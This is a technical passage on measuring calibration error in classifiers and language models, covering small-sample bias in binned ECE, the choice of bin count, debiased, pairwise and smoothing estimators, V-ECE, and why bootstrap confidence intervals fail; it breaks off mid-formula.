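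The squared form behaves similarly. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* derives the expected value of the squared binned error. Leaving out a small correction for bins that may be empty, it is

$$\sum_b w_b\,\mu_b^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_b \sigma_b^2$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of the population in bin $b$, $\mu_b$ is the bin's real average gap, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the difference between outcome and confidence in the bin. The left-hand sum is the real binned error, and the right-hand sum is noise. As the real error grows, the noise stays roughly constant, but it adds less to the measured error after we take the square root. With a null RMS value of 0.04, a real error of 0.05 is measured as about 0.064, and a real error of 0.20 as about 0.204.

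Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulation because the true calibration error of a real model is unknown. They chose a distribution of confidences and a curve giving the probability of being right at each confidence, which together determine the true error. To keep the simulations realistic, they fitted the distributions and curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers. They then drew a sample of simulated answers and computed its binned error, repeated this 1,000 times, and subtracted the true error from the average binned error.

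One simulation used the confidences of ResNet-110, a classifier of small photographs, and made the simulated model perfectly calibrated. Across a million tests of 200 answers each, with 15 equal-width bins, the RMS calibration error was consistently far above zero, even though the fitted confidences average 0.98, where outcomes vary little. The squared formula suggests an explanation, since any bin that contains answers adds about $\sigma_b^2/n$ to the expected squared error, however few answers it holds. A handful of answers with confidences around 0.5 can therefore add more noise than the much larger number in the top bin.

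Roelofs and colleagues also varied the true error while keeping the confidences the same. The bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models and generally decreased as the true error grew. With 5,000 answers, binned error could still be 0.02 too high for a calibrated model. The formula gives a similar figure of 0.022 for 5,000 answers, assuming 15 bins and confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1. For 200 answers, it gives 0.11.

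Roelofs and colleagues found that, with 200 answers, a measured calibration error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of confidences. Subtracting a standard allowance for noise therefore would not correct the measured error.

In their simulations, equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three image sets. *Mixed neural posterior estimation* reports the reverse for null ECE, with systematically higher values for equal-mass bins. The two results use different formulas, which may explain the disagreement. A sparse bin adds as much noise as a full one to the squared error, but it adds less to the absolute error, in proportion to $\sqrt{n_b}$. Equal-mass binning avoids sparse bins, so it helps more with RMS calibration error than with ECE.

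### Why the bias does not cancel in comparisons

Small-sample bias can inflate two models' measured calibration errors by different amounts even when they answer the same questions, because the bias depends on each model's true calibration error and confidences as well as the number of questions and bins.

Small samples inflate measured calibration error more when the true error is small, which makes real differences between models look smaller. With a null RMS value of 0.04, two models with true errors of 0 and 0.05 would have measured errors of about 0.04 and 0.064, a gap about half the true one.

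Data from Sadatsafavi and colleagues show this compression. They used the records of 40,830 heart-attack patients to predict 30-day mortality. They fitted one model on 8,830 patients, which made it well calibrated, and another on only 500, which made it poorly calibrated. They then evaluated both on samples of different sizes from the remaining 32,000 patients, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. They measured calibration with the integrated calibration index, which averages the absolute gap along a smooth curve instead of in bins.

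| Patients in the test sample | Well-calibrated model | Poorly calibrated model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0194 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0170 | 2.4 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0164 | 3.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0159 | 3.6 |

The well-calibrated model's score fell by two-thirds as the sample grew, while the poorly calibrated model's fell by less than a fifth. At 500 patients, a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 0.0120, so nearly all of the well-calibrated model's 0.0130 was noise. The errors are small in absolute terms because only 7% of the patients died, but the pattern matches the folding formula's prediction. The bias also persists when a smooth curve replaces the bins.

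Because noise in ECE depends on the models' confidences, it can make a miscalibrated model rank ahead of a calibrated one. The noise is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it is lower for more accurate models. With 1,000 questions and ten equal-mass bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy has a null ECE of 0.039, while one with 95% accuracy has a null ECE of 0.017. If the more accurate model were overconfident by 0.03 in every bin, its ECE would average 0.032 by the folding formula, still lower than the calibrated model's 0.039. More questions would correct the ranking, but repeating the comparison with 1,000 questions would usually produce the same wrong ranking.

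Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias can change practical decisions. For each of ten image classifiers, they compared three recalibration methods to find which gave the lowest calibration error. The method with the lowest error on the usual binned measure also had the lowest estimated true error for only three of the ten classifiers, about what picking at random would achieve. The exact success rate is uncertain because there were only ten classifiers and the true errors were estimated from fitted curves. However, using the same test images for all the methods in each comparison did not make the choices reliable.

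The objection holds when both models have errors much larger than the noise, because the bias is then negligible for both. It also holds when the two models have the same true error and the same distribution of confidences, but then their calibration errors don't differ.

### Smaller samples from one benchmark

In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) show how sample size affects a language model's ECE. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences that link pronouns to occupations, to compare models' pronoun probabilities with human judgements of which pronoun was stereotyped. They then drew 100 random subsets of each size from the 771 sentences and computed DeepSeek-8B's ECE on each.

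| Sentences | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The mean ECE on 50 sentences was 0.023 higher than on 500, although the model and the source of the sentences were the same. The full set also gave an ECE of 0.240. That figure is a plug-in estimate, so it may still be biased upward.

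An increase of 0.023 is low for such a small sample. Even with only five equal-mass bins, a perfectly calibrated model with DeepSeek-8B's agreement rate of 65% would have a null ECE of about 0.12 on 50 sentences. The increase is probably smaller because DeepSeek-8B is so badly miscalibrated on this task that most of its gaps are too large to change sign by chance. The WinoBias result therefore provides little evidence of how much a small sample would inflate the ECE of a well-calibrated model.

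For a single test of 50 sentences, the scatter matters more than the bias. With a standard deviation of 0.038, results of 0.22 and 0.30 would both be unremarkable. The table understates the scatter at 500 sentences because any two subsets of 500 from a pool of 771 share many sentences. The standard correction for sampling without replacement raises that standard deviation from 0.008 to about 0.013. With the same correction applied at 50 sentences, the scatter falls by a factor of about three when the sample grows tenfold, consistent with the usual square-root rule.

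### Why small subgroups look worse calibrated

Evaluators often compare calibration between groups, such as benchmark subjects, languages or patient populations. The smaller group has the higher null ECE, so it tends to look worse calibrated even if the model is equally well calibrated for both. According to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), researchers commonly use standard calibration metrics to compare groups of different sizes despite this bias.

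With the same accuracy and number of bins, a group 20 times smaller has a null ECE about 4.5 times higher. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise malignant lesions in a set of Brazilian skin-lesion photographs with roughly this imbalance between patients with light and dark skin. They repeated the experiment over 25 splits of the data. On several calibration metrics, the models appeared better calibrated for patients with light skin than for those with dark skin.

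When Ricci Lara and colleagues reduced the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one, the differences disappeared. A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so this alone doesn't prove the differences were spurious. They therefore created a million artificial cases with known probabilities and compared full test sets with random subsets a tenth their size. When the predictions were perfectly calibrated, the smaller sets had significantly higher ECE. The effect became less noticeable as they made the predictions more miscalibrated, in line with the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues.

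Models may also be truly miscalibrated for small groups, since Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that marginalised groups are often under-represented in the data used to build and test a model. A comparison that doesn't correct for the bias cannot separate real miscalibration from the effect of group size. In one published comparison they cite, the largest racial or ethnic group was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

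### Choosing the number of bins

Using too few bins lowers the measured ECE by hiding miscalibration, while using too many raises it by adding noise. The measured ECE can therefore be above or below the true calibration error, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the ECE alone.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put a limit on the combined error. They assume that accuracy changes gradually, by at most $L$ times any change in confidence. For $B$ equal-width bins and $n$ answers, they prove that the average distance between the measured ECE and the true calibration error is at most

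$$\underbrace{\frac{1+L}{B}}_{\text{loss from binning}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}}_{\text{chance variation}}$$

More bins make the left-hand term smaller and the right-hand term larger. The sum is smallest when the number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of $n$, and the limit on the error then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. The same rates apply to equal-mass bins. With eight times as many questions, an evaluator should use twice as many bins and can expect the limit to halve. Reducing the limit tenfold takes 1,000 times as many questions.

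These rates are more useful than the formula's actual values. For $L = 1$ and 1,000 questions, the best number of bins is about 23, but the formula guarantees accuracy only to within 0.27, which is too coarse to distinguish models with calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.06. The formula covers the worst case, and typical estimation errors are much smaller.

Neither common way of choosing bins follows the cube-root rule. With 15 bins at every sample size, noise disappears as the sample grows, but the loss from binning remains. With 100 answers in every bin, the number of bins grows in proportion to $n$, which is too fast, and the noise remains. The ResNet-110 simulation and the ImageNet experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggest that 15 bins can be too many for 200 answers and too few for 25,000.

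No rule based on sample size alone can give the best number of bins for a particular model. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number with the least bias grew with the sample, but also depended on the model's confidences and its true calibration. For a perfectly calibrated model, which has no miscalibration for wide bins to average out, the best number was four or fewer. An evaluator would therefore need to know how well calibrated the model is before choosing the bins to measure its calibration.

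The best number of bins also depends on whether the aim is to estimate the error or only to detect it. For detection, Kipnis calculates the largest number of bins that keeps the combined risk of a false alarm and a missed detection below a chosen level. In the example with 50 regular cycles of error, 303 bins is the most that 5,000 observations allow for a combined risk of 10%. This maximum is proportional to the square of the sample size and the fourth power of the error, so halving the error would lower it from 303 bins to 18, too few to resolve the 50 cycles.

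Better bin edges cannot improve on the $n^{-1/3}$ rate for estimating the error. Futami and Fujisawa point out that no method can guarantee a faster rate assuming only that accuracy changes gradually. When accuracy follows a smoother curve, other methods can use the smoothness to converge faster, but binning cannot. It replaces every confidence with its bin's average, and the resulting loss is still proportional to bin width.

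## Estimators that reduce the bias

Several estimators reduce the upward bias of binned ECE in small samples. Some subtract the expected noise, while others change how the evaluator chooses the bins or use no bins. They don't all estimate the same quantity, so two of them can give different results even with unlimited data.

### Subtracting the part due to chance

Bröcker, and separately Ferro and Fricker, proposed a debiased estimator for weather forecasts in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues later analysed it for machine learning. It needs only the size, mean confidence and accuracy of each bin. The evaluator squares each bin's gap, subtracts an estimate of the squared gap that chance alone would produce, and takes the weighted average:

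$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b)^2 - \frac{\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

The chance part is the variance of the bin's accuracy, $p(1-p)/n_b$. The evaluator doesn't know the real probability $p$, so the formula substitutes the observed accuracy. On average this slightly underestimates $p(1-p)$, and dividing by $n_b - 1$ instead of $n_b$ corrects the error.

For the worked example of 100 answers, the calculation is:

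| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Squared gap | Chance correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.0126 | −0.0101 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.0100 | 0.0130 | −0.0030 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.0025 | 0.0084 | −0.0059 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0000 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 |
| **Average** | | **0.0050** | **0.0093** | **−0.0043** |

Subtracting the correction of 0.0093 from the plug-in value of 0.005 gives a debiased estimate of −0.0043. A squared error cannot be negative, so the evaluator reports zero.

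A negative estimate means that the gaps were smaller than chance alone would produce on average. Well-calibrated models often get negative estimates, because if the true error is 0 and the estimates average 0, some must fall below 0. With five equally noisy bins, a calibrated model would get a negative estimate in roughly 60% of tests.

A negative estimate doesn't mean that the model is calibrated. With 100 answers in these five bins, a calibrated model's estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.006. A model with a real gap of 0.05 in every bin has a squared calibration error of 0.0025, and an estimate of −0.0043 is only about one standard deviation below that.

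*V-ECE* points out that replacing a negative estimate with zero can only bring it closer to the truth. But an evaluator who averages estimates over several subjects or test sets should average them before replacing a negative result with zero. Replacing each one first raises the estimates that chance made negative but leaves those it made too high, which brings back the upward bias.

Kumar and colleagues tested the debiased estimator on CIFAR-10. They treated 7,000 images as the whole population, so they knew the true binned error. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size and compared both estimators with the true error. The debiased estimates were much closer to it, especially with small samples or many bins.

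### What debiasing cannot fix

The debiased estimator removes noise from the binned error, but it cannot recover miscalibration that the bins hide. The guarantee from Kumar and colleagues applies to models that use a limited set of confidence values, with one bin for each. Language models that state their confidence in words come close to meeting this condition because they use only a few values.

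The correction divides by $n_b - 1$, so it is undefined for a bin with a single answer. The implementation in *V-ECE* counts such bins as zero. Taking the square root of the final estimate reintroduces bias.

The correction also applies only to squared error. Kumar and colleagues propose a similar adjustment for binned ECE, which did well in their experiments, but they don't prove that it works in general. *V-ECE* explains why no exact correction can exist. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.5 and its real probability of being right is $\theta$. The average result of any estimator that uses $n$ answers is a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree at most $n$. The absolute error, $|\theta - 0.5|$, is not a polynomial because it has a sharp corner at 0.5. The squared error, $(\theta - 0.5)^2$, is a polynomial of degree two, so two answers are enough for an unbiased estimate.

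### Multiplying the errors of different answers

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, work with pairs of answers instead of bin averages. Let $u_i = y_i - c_i$ be the error on answer $i$. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer has an error of 0.2 and a wrong one has an error of −0.8. In each bin, the evaluator multiplies the errors of every two different answers and averages the products. The estimate is the weighted average over bins:

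$$\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n_b(n_b-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} u_i u_j$$

The plug-in formula squares the bin's mean error, which is the same as multiplying the errors of every pair of answers, including each answer paired with itself, and averaging the products. The self-pairs cause the bias because their products, $u_i^2$, are positive even when the model is perfectly calibrated. For two different answers that are independent, the expected product is the product of their expected errors, which is 0 for a calibrated model and $\mu^2$ for a bin with a real gap of $\mu$.

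A bin of three answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, shows the difference. If the model is calibrated, the possible results are:

| Right, out of 3 | Probability | Plug-in squared gap | Pairwise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.018 | −0.093 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.218 | 0.107 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| **Expected value** | | **0.053** | **0.000** |

The pairwise estimate is right on average, but any single estimate from three answers can be far off.

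When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the pairwise and debiased estimators give the same result. When confidences vary within a bin, the debiased formula treats some of that variation as chance and subtracts too much. For a calibrated model, the excess is about 1% of the correction in a typical bin of width 0.1, but about 12.5% in a bin from 0.5 to 1.

Lee and colleagues used almost the same formula in T-Cal, a 2023 test for miscalibration, but divided by $n_b^2$ instead of $n_b(n_b-1)$. This lowers the estimated squared error by 5% in bins of 20 answers. Sun and colleagues changed the divisor to reduce this bias.

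Very narrow bins make the pairwise estimate too low for miscalibrated models, because a bin with one answer has no pairs and contributes nothing. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, an estimate from 100 answers spread over 100 equally likely bins would capture only about 63% of the binned squared error on average. They recommend increasing the number of bins as $n^{2/5}$ if accuracy changes gradually with confidence. With 1,000 times as many questions, an evaluator would use about 16 times as many bins, compared with ten times under the cube-root rule for the plug-in estimator.

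Both estimators also assume independent answers. When several questions share a passage, the products of their errors can be positive on average even for a calibrated model, which makes the estimate too high. An evaluator using the pairwise version can avoid this by leaving out pairs of questions about the same passage.

### The monotonic sweep

Roelofs and colleagues keep the plug-in formula but let the data determine the number of bins. Their method, the monotonic sweep, assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into two equal-mass bins, then three, then four, and so on, until a bin is less accurate than the one below it in confidence. The evaluator then computes the binned error with one fewer bin.

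In the worked example, five bins fail because accuracy falls from 0.60 in the first bin to 0.55 in the second. If the right answers are evenly spread within each original bin, four bins pass, with accuracies of 0.59, 0.65, 0.77 and 0.91. The RMS calibration error is then 0.032, less than half the 0.071 with five bins.

Roelofs and colleagues justify the assumption with a result about classifiers trained by maximum likelihood, which adjusts a model to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With unlimited data, such a classifier's accuracy should rise with its confidence, so they treat any fall as noise. This is less certain for confidence that a language model states in words, because the usual training doesn't directly fit those statements to how often the model is right. If a model really is less accurate at 95% confidence than at 90%, the sweep will tend to stop early and average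 away the difference.

In simulations based on ten image classifiers, the sweep had a mean absolute bias of 0.347, compared with 0.504 for the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins (both apparently in percentage points). The sweep's advantage was largest in small samples, and its results also varied less. However, accuracy rose with confidence in every simulation, as the sweep assumes, so the comparison doesn't test how well the sweep works when that assumption is false.

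For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator had significantly less bias than the sweep. The sweep tends to choose a poor number of bins for these models, and it never gives negative results to offset the positive ones. Which estimator is less biased therefore depends on how miscalibrated the model is.

The sweep did improve the choice of recalibration method. When Roelofs and colleagues used it to choose among three methods, the choice matched the one based on the estimated true error for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the usual binned measure.

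### Smoothing and distance from calibration

The remaining measures are easier to compare with another definition of absolute calibration error. Give each level of confidence $C$ a weight $w(C)$ between −1 and 1, multiply it by the difference between outcome and confidence, and average over all questions. The highest possible average is the true calibration error:

$$\max_{|w| \le 1} \mathbb{E}\big[w(C)\,(Y - C)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Pr(Y=1 \mid C) - C|\,\big]$$

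The best weights are 1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, so that every gap counts as positive. Binned ECE uses one weight per bin, chosen from the same answers used to compute the score.

Smooth calibration error lets the weights change by no more than the confidence does. Kernel calibration error, which Widmann and colleagues introduced in 2019, limits the weights with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two confidences are. An evaluator can estimate its square in much the same way as with the pairwise estimator, using all pairs of answers and giving more influence to pairs with similar confidences. The estimate needs no bins and averages 0 for a calibrated model. But the error's size depends on the kernel, so a kernel calibration error of 0.05 does not mean that the model's confidence is off by 0.05.

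Distance from calibration, which Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the smallest average change to a model's confidences that would make it perfectly calibrated. It gives a more sensible result for the model that Kumar and colleagues constructed, which has confidences between 0.49 and 0.51 and a true calibration error of at least 0.49. Replacing each confidence with its bin's average would calibrate that model and move no confidence by more than 0.02, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.02.

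Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, is a practical measure related to this distance. The evaluator places each answer's error, $y_i - c_i$, at its confidence on a line from 0 to 1 and spreads it over nearby values with a bell-shaped curve. Neighbouring errors of opposite sign then partly cancel. Smooth ECE is the absolute value of the smoothed total, averaged over the answers. The method sets the curve's width equal to the resulting smooth ECE, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it. With unlimited data, smooth ECE equals the true calibration error if the model is overconfident everywhere or underconfident everywhere. It can be lower than the true error if the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

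Kernel regression also smooths, but it estimates the ordinary calibration error. It computes the accuracy at each confidence as a weighted average over answers with similar confidences, then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Choosing the kernel's width involves the same trade-off as choosing a bin's width. Roelofs and colleagues tested a version by Zhang and colleagues. It had the least bias of any method they tested for perfectly calibrated models, but by far the most in their realistic simulations. They attribute the poor result to a kernel and a width rule that did not suit realistic confidences.

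### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, avoid both bins and smoothing by adding up errors in order of confidence. After the first $k$ answers, the running total is

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i - c_i)$$

If an evaluator plots this total against $k/n$, the slope over any stretch is the average gap between accuracy and confidence there. The line stays roughly flat where the model is calibrated, rises where it is underconfident and falls where it is overconfident. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues summarise the plot by its range (the highest total minus the lowest) or by its largest distance from zero.

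In the worked example, the totals at the end of the five bins are 0.01, −0.01, 0, −0.02 and −0.02, so the range is 0.03. Updating the total after every answer would probably increase the range somewhat. The large-sample formula from Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues gives a range of about 0.065 for a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences, so these 100 answers again show no sign of miscalibration.

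The evaluator has no settings to choose, and the range for a calibrated model shrinks towards 0 in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues compare this with binned errors that stay above 0 however large the sample, but binned errors do so only when the number of answers per bin stays limited. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also weight bins by width instead of by the number of answers, so their binned values are not the usual ECE.

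The range measures the largest net error over any continuous stretch of confidence. If a model is overconfident by 0.10 everywhere, its range and its ECE are both 0.10. If it alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence of 0.10 across ten equal groups of answers, its ECE is still 0.10, but its range is 0.01. The range is therefore more sensitive to broad patterns of miscalibration than to errors that alternate.

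Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put answers with tied confidences in random order, which adds noise when a model gives most of its answers the same confidence. Recording the running total only after each distinct confidence value would avoid this noise.

In *TCE*, Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) instead measure the percentage of predictions that differ significantly from the observed accuracy in their bin. More data can make this percentage misleading. Suppose a calibrated model has 10,000 answers spread evenly over confidences from 0.8 to 0.9, all in one bin. The bin's accuracy would be very close to 0.85, and about 86% of the predictions would differ significantly from it. Matsubara and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting the size of each bin.

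### Isotonic reliability diagrams

Isotonic regression fits the curve that best matches the outcomes without falling as confidence rises. It starts with a separate group for each confidence value. Whenever a group has lower accuracy than the group before it, the method merges the two, and it repeats this until accuracy no longer falls. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan used the fitted curve in 2021 to draw reliability diagrams that don't require choosing bins.

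If each bin in the worked example has a single confidence value, the first two bins merge with an accuracy of 0.575, the next two merge with an accuracy of 0.775, and the last stays at 0.95. Dimitriadis and colleagues measure miscalibration as the reduction in the Brier score when these fitted accuracies replace the original confidences. Here it falls from 0.1815 to 0.1770, so the miscalibration is 0.0045, close to the plug-in squared error of 0.005.

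Like the monotonic sweep, isotonic regression can hide a real fall in accuracy by averaging over it. It also fits the curve and measures the improvement on the same answers, so part of the improvement is due to chance. *V-ECE* reports tests in which this measure was too high 99% of the time, and typically more than four times the true squared error.

### V-ECE

V-ECE avoids this problem by fitting a recalibration function on some answers and scoring it on others. The evaluator splits the answers into five parts and fits a function on four of them that predicts accuracy from confidence. On the fifth part, the evaluator checks whether each prediction is above or below the original confidence, and repeats the process until every part has served as the test. The estimate is

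$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(y_i - c_i)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the fitted function raises the confidence of answer $i$, −1 if it lowers it, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model is right on 85% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. If the fitted function predicts 88%, these answers contribute 0.05 on average, which is the real gap, because the function only has to get the direction of the correction right. If it predicts 91%, they contribute −0.05. Mistakes in the fitted function can therefore only lower the expected estimate, so V-ECE is at or below the true error on average before any negative result is set to zero.

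For squared error, V-ECE uses the improvement in the Brier score on the held-out answers. The fitted function then has to predict the accuracy itself, not just the direction. In the paper's tests with two-class models, V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the absolute error but less than half of the squared error.

The evaluator still has to choose the type of function. The default starts with temperature scaling and adds a correction built from decision trees. A function that is too simple can miss miscalibration even with unlimited data, while a function that is too flexible can get the direction wrong in small samples.

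### How the estimators compare

| Method | What it estimates | What the evaluator chooses | Result for a calibrated model | Does more data always help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE | Binned absolute error | Number and type of bins | Too high | No, fixed bins still hide error |
| Debiased | Binned squared error | Number and type of bins | About 0 on average, often negative | No, fixed bins still hide error |
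| Pairwise | Binned squared error | Number and type of bins | Exactly 0 on average, often negative | No, fixed bins still hide error |
| Monotonic sweep | True calibration error | Nothing | Too high | Only if accuracy rises with confidence |
| Kernel regression | True calibration error | Kernel and its width | Usually too high | Only if the kernel narrows at a suitable rate |
| Kernel calibration error | Its own quantity | Kernel | 0 on average with the pairwise version | Yes, for its own quantity |
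| Smooth ECE | A quantity related to distance from calibration | Nothing | Too high | Yes, for its own quantity |
| Cumulative range | Largest total error over a stretch of confidence | Nothing | Too high, but shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Yes, for its own quantity |
| Isotonic regression | True squared error | Nothing | Too high | Only if accuracy rises with confidence |
| V-ECE | True absolute or squared error | Recalibration function | At or below 0 on average before rounding up to zero | Only if the function can fit the real pattern |

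*V-ECE* includes the broadest direct comparison of these methods, using 176 two-class models trained on 22 tabular datasets. Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to one particular class. To know the true error, the authors trained a separate model to predict the outcome from each confidence, treated its predictions as the real probabilities, and drew new outcomes from them. They did this three times for each of the 176 models, which gave 528 tests.

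The table shows the median ratio of the estimate to the true error. It also gives the total size of each method's mistakes as a percentage of the total true error, so lower is better. All the binned methods used 15 bins.

| Method | Absolute error: median ratio | Absolute error: total mistakes | Squared error: median ratio | Squared error: total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned, equal-width | 1.33 | 34% | 2.54 | 77% |
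| Binned, equal-mass | 1.21 | 28% | 1.39 | 38% |
| Debiased, equal-width | – | – | 0.97 | 25% |
| Isotonic regression, average gap | 1.40 | 34% | 2.12 | 62% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 37% | – | – |
| Kernel regression | 2.20 | 88% | 7.05 | 289% |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 22% | 0.48 | 25% |

For squared error, the debiased estimator's typical result was almost exactly right. *V-ECE* states in its text that its estimator was significantly more accurate, but the detailed results show a statistical tie. The debiased estimator is also much simpler, and its estimates fell both above and below the true value, while V-ECE's were usually too low.

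V-ECE had the smallest absolute error in the table, although equal-mass binning was not significantly worse. Smooth ECE did poorly partly because it measures a different quantity from the true calibration error. Its smoothing width also equals its own value, so it smooths very little when a model is nearly calibrated, as most of these models were (the median true error was 0.012).

These results may not carry over to small tests of language models. The smallest test set had more than 900 examples, and the models tested did not share language models' tendency to state confidence in a few round numbers. With 100 answers, V-ECE would fit each recalibration function on only 80.

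Estimators with less bias did not always rank models better. *V-ECE* ranked the eight models for each dataset by absolute error, and the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.79 for equal-width binned ECE and 0.66 for the V-ECE estimator. The models shared much of the upward bias in binned ECE, so it distorted their order less than the estimates themselves. Binned error did worse when Roelofs and colleagues used it to choose recalibration methods, but they were comparing versions of the same classifier, whose true errors are likely to be closer together.

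## Confidence intervals and significance tests for calibration error

A debiased estimate is close to the truth on average, but any single estimate can be far off, so an evaluator needs an interval around it or a test of whether chance alone could explain it. This is fairly simple for accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark score as an average over questions and uses the ordinary standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that such intervals are too narrow for small evaluations. They can also include impossible values. In the top bin of the worked example, where 19 of 20 answers are right, the usual 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.85 to 1.05. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 0.76 to 0.99.

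Calibration error is harder because it isn't an average of scores for individual questions, and because it cannot be negative.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. For the 100 answers in the worked example, it works like this:

1. Draw 100 answers at random from the 100, with replacement. Each keeps its confidence and its label, and some appear more than once.
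2. Compute the ECE of this new set.
3. Repeat both steps at least 1,000 times.
4. For a 90% interval, take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

Resampling works well for accuracy because the resampled accuracies centre on the observed one, but the resampled ECEs do not centre on the observed ECE. In the worked example, the observed ECE is 0.06, but by the folding formula the resampled ECEs average about 0.09, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.14. The interval excludes zero, even though a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of 0.07 on the same test.

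The bootstrap treats the 100 answers as the whole population. The first bin's accuracy of 0.60 becomes its true accuracy, so the gap of 0.05 becomes a real gap, even if it arose purely by chance. Resampling then adds more chance deviation. For a perfectly calibrated model, the added deviation is about as large as the original, so the resampled ECEs average $\sqrt{2}$ times the null ECE.

Switching to a debiased estimator removes only the second layer of bias, which comes from resampling. In the worked example, the debiased squared error is −0.0043, but the debiased estimates from the resamples average about 0.005, which is the plug-in value. Because the resamples are drawn from these 100 answers, that average is correct for a population consisting of those answers but not for the model.

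The other problem is that the estimate behaves differently when the true error is zero. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler task, estimating $\theta^2$ from the average $X$ of $n$ measurements that each have mean $\theta$ and variance 1. If $\theta$ is 1 and $n$ is 100, $X^2$ varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If $\theta$ is 0, $X^2$ averages 0.01 and can never fall below the true value of 0. The usual justification for the bootstrap assumes that small chance deviations shift the estimate in proportion to their size. At $\theta = 0$ the shift equals the square of the deviation, so the justification fails.

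Sun and colleagues used simulations to measure how often 90% intervals contain the true calibration error. They set the true error at a range of levels and generated 1,000 datasets of 100 answers at each level. In their simplest setting, confidences were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and fell into ten bins, so each bin held about ten answers. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value far less than 90% of the time for models with little calibration error, where an evaluator most needs to know whether the error is real.

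Two other general methods, subsampling and the HulC, reached 90%, but their intervals were much wider. Subsampling computes the estimate on many small subsets of the data, which had ten answers each in this case. The HulC splits the data into a few parts, computes an estimate from each, and uses the range of those estimates as the interval.

### An interval that allows for zero error

Sun and colleagues base their own interval on the pairwise estimate of squared error, $T$. Let $g(C)$ be the real gap at confidence $C$, $p(C)$ the real probability of being right, and $w$ the width of a bin. For large samples, $T$ roughly follows a normal distribution with these properties:

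| Model | Mean of $T$ | Standard deviation of $T$ | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 0 | $\sigma_0/(n\sqrt{w})$ | $\sigma_0^2 = 2\int c^2(1-c)^2\,dc$ |
| Miscalibrated | True squared error | $\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}$ | $\sigma_1^2 = \mathrm{Var}[g(C)^2] + 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(C)^2\,p(C)(1-p(C))\big]$ |

The integral is over the possible range of confidences. With fixed bins, 100 times as many answers reduce the spread by a factor of 100 for a calibrated model, but only by a factor of 10 for a miscalibrated one. The two cases need different formulas because every term in $\sigma_1^2$ contains the gap, which makes $\sigma_1$ equal to 0 for a calibrated model.

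The interval starts as the ordinary one. Let $T^+$ be $T$, or 0 if $T$ is negative, and let $\hat\sigma_1$ be the value of $\sigma_1$ estimated from the observed gaps. For a 90% interval, the limits are

$$T^+ \pm 1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

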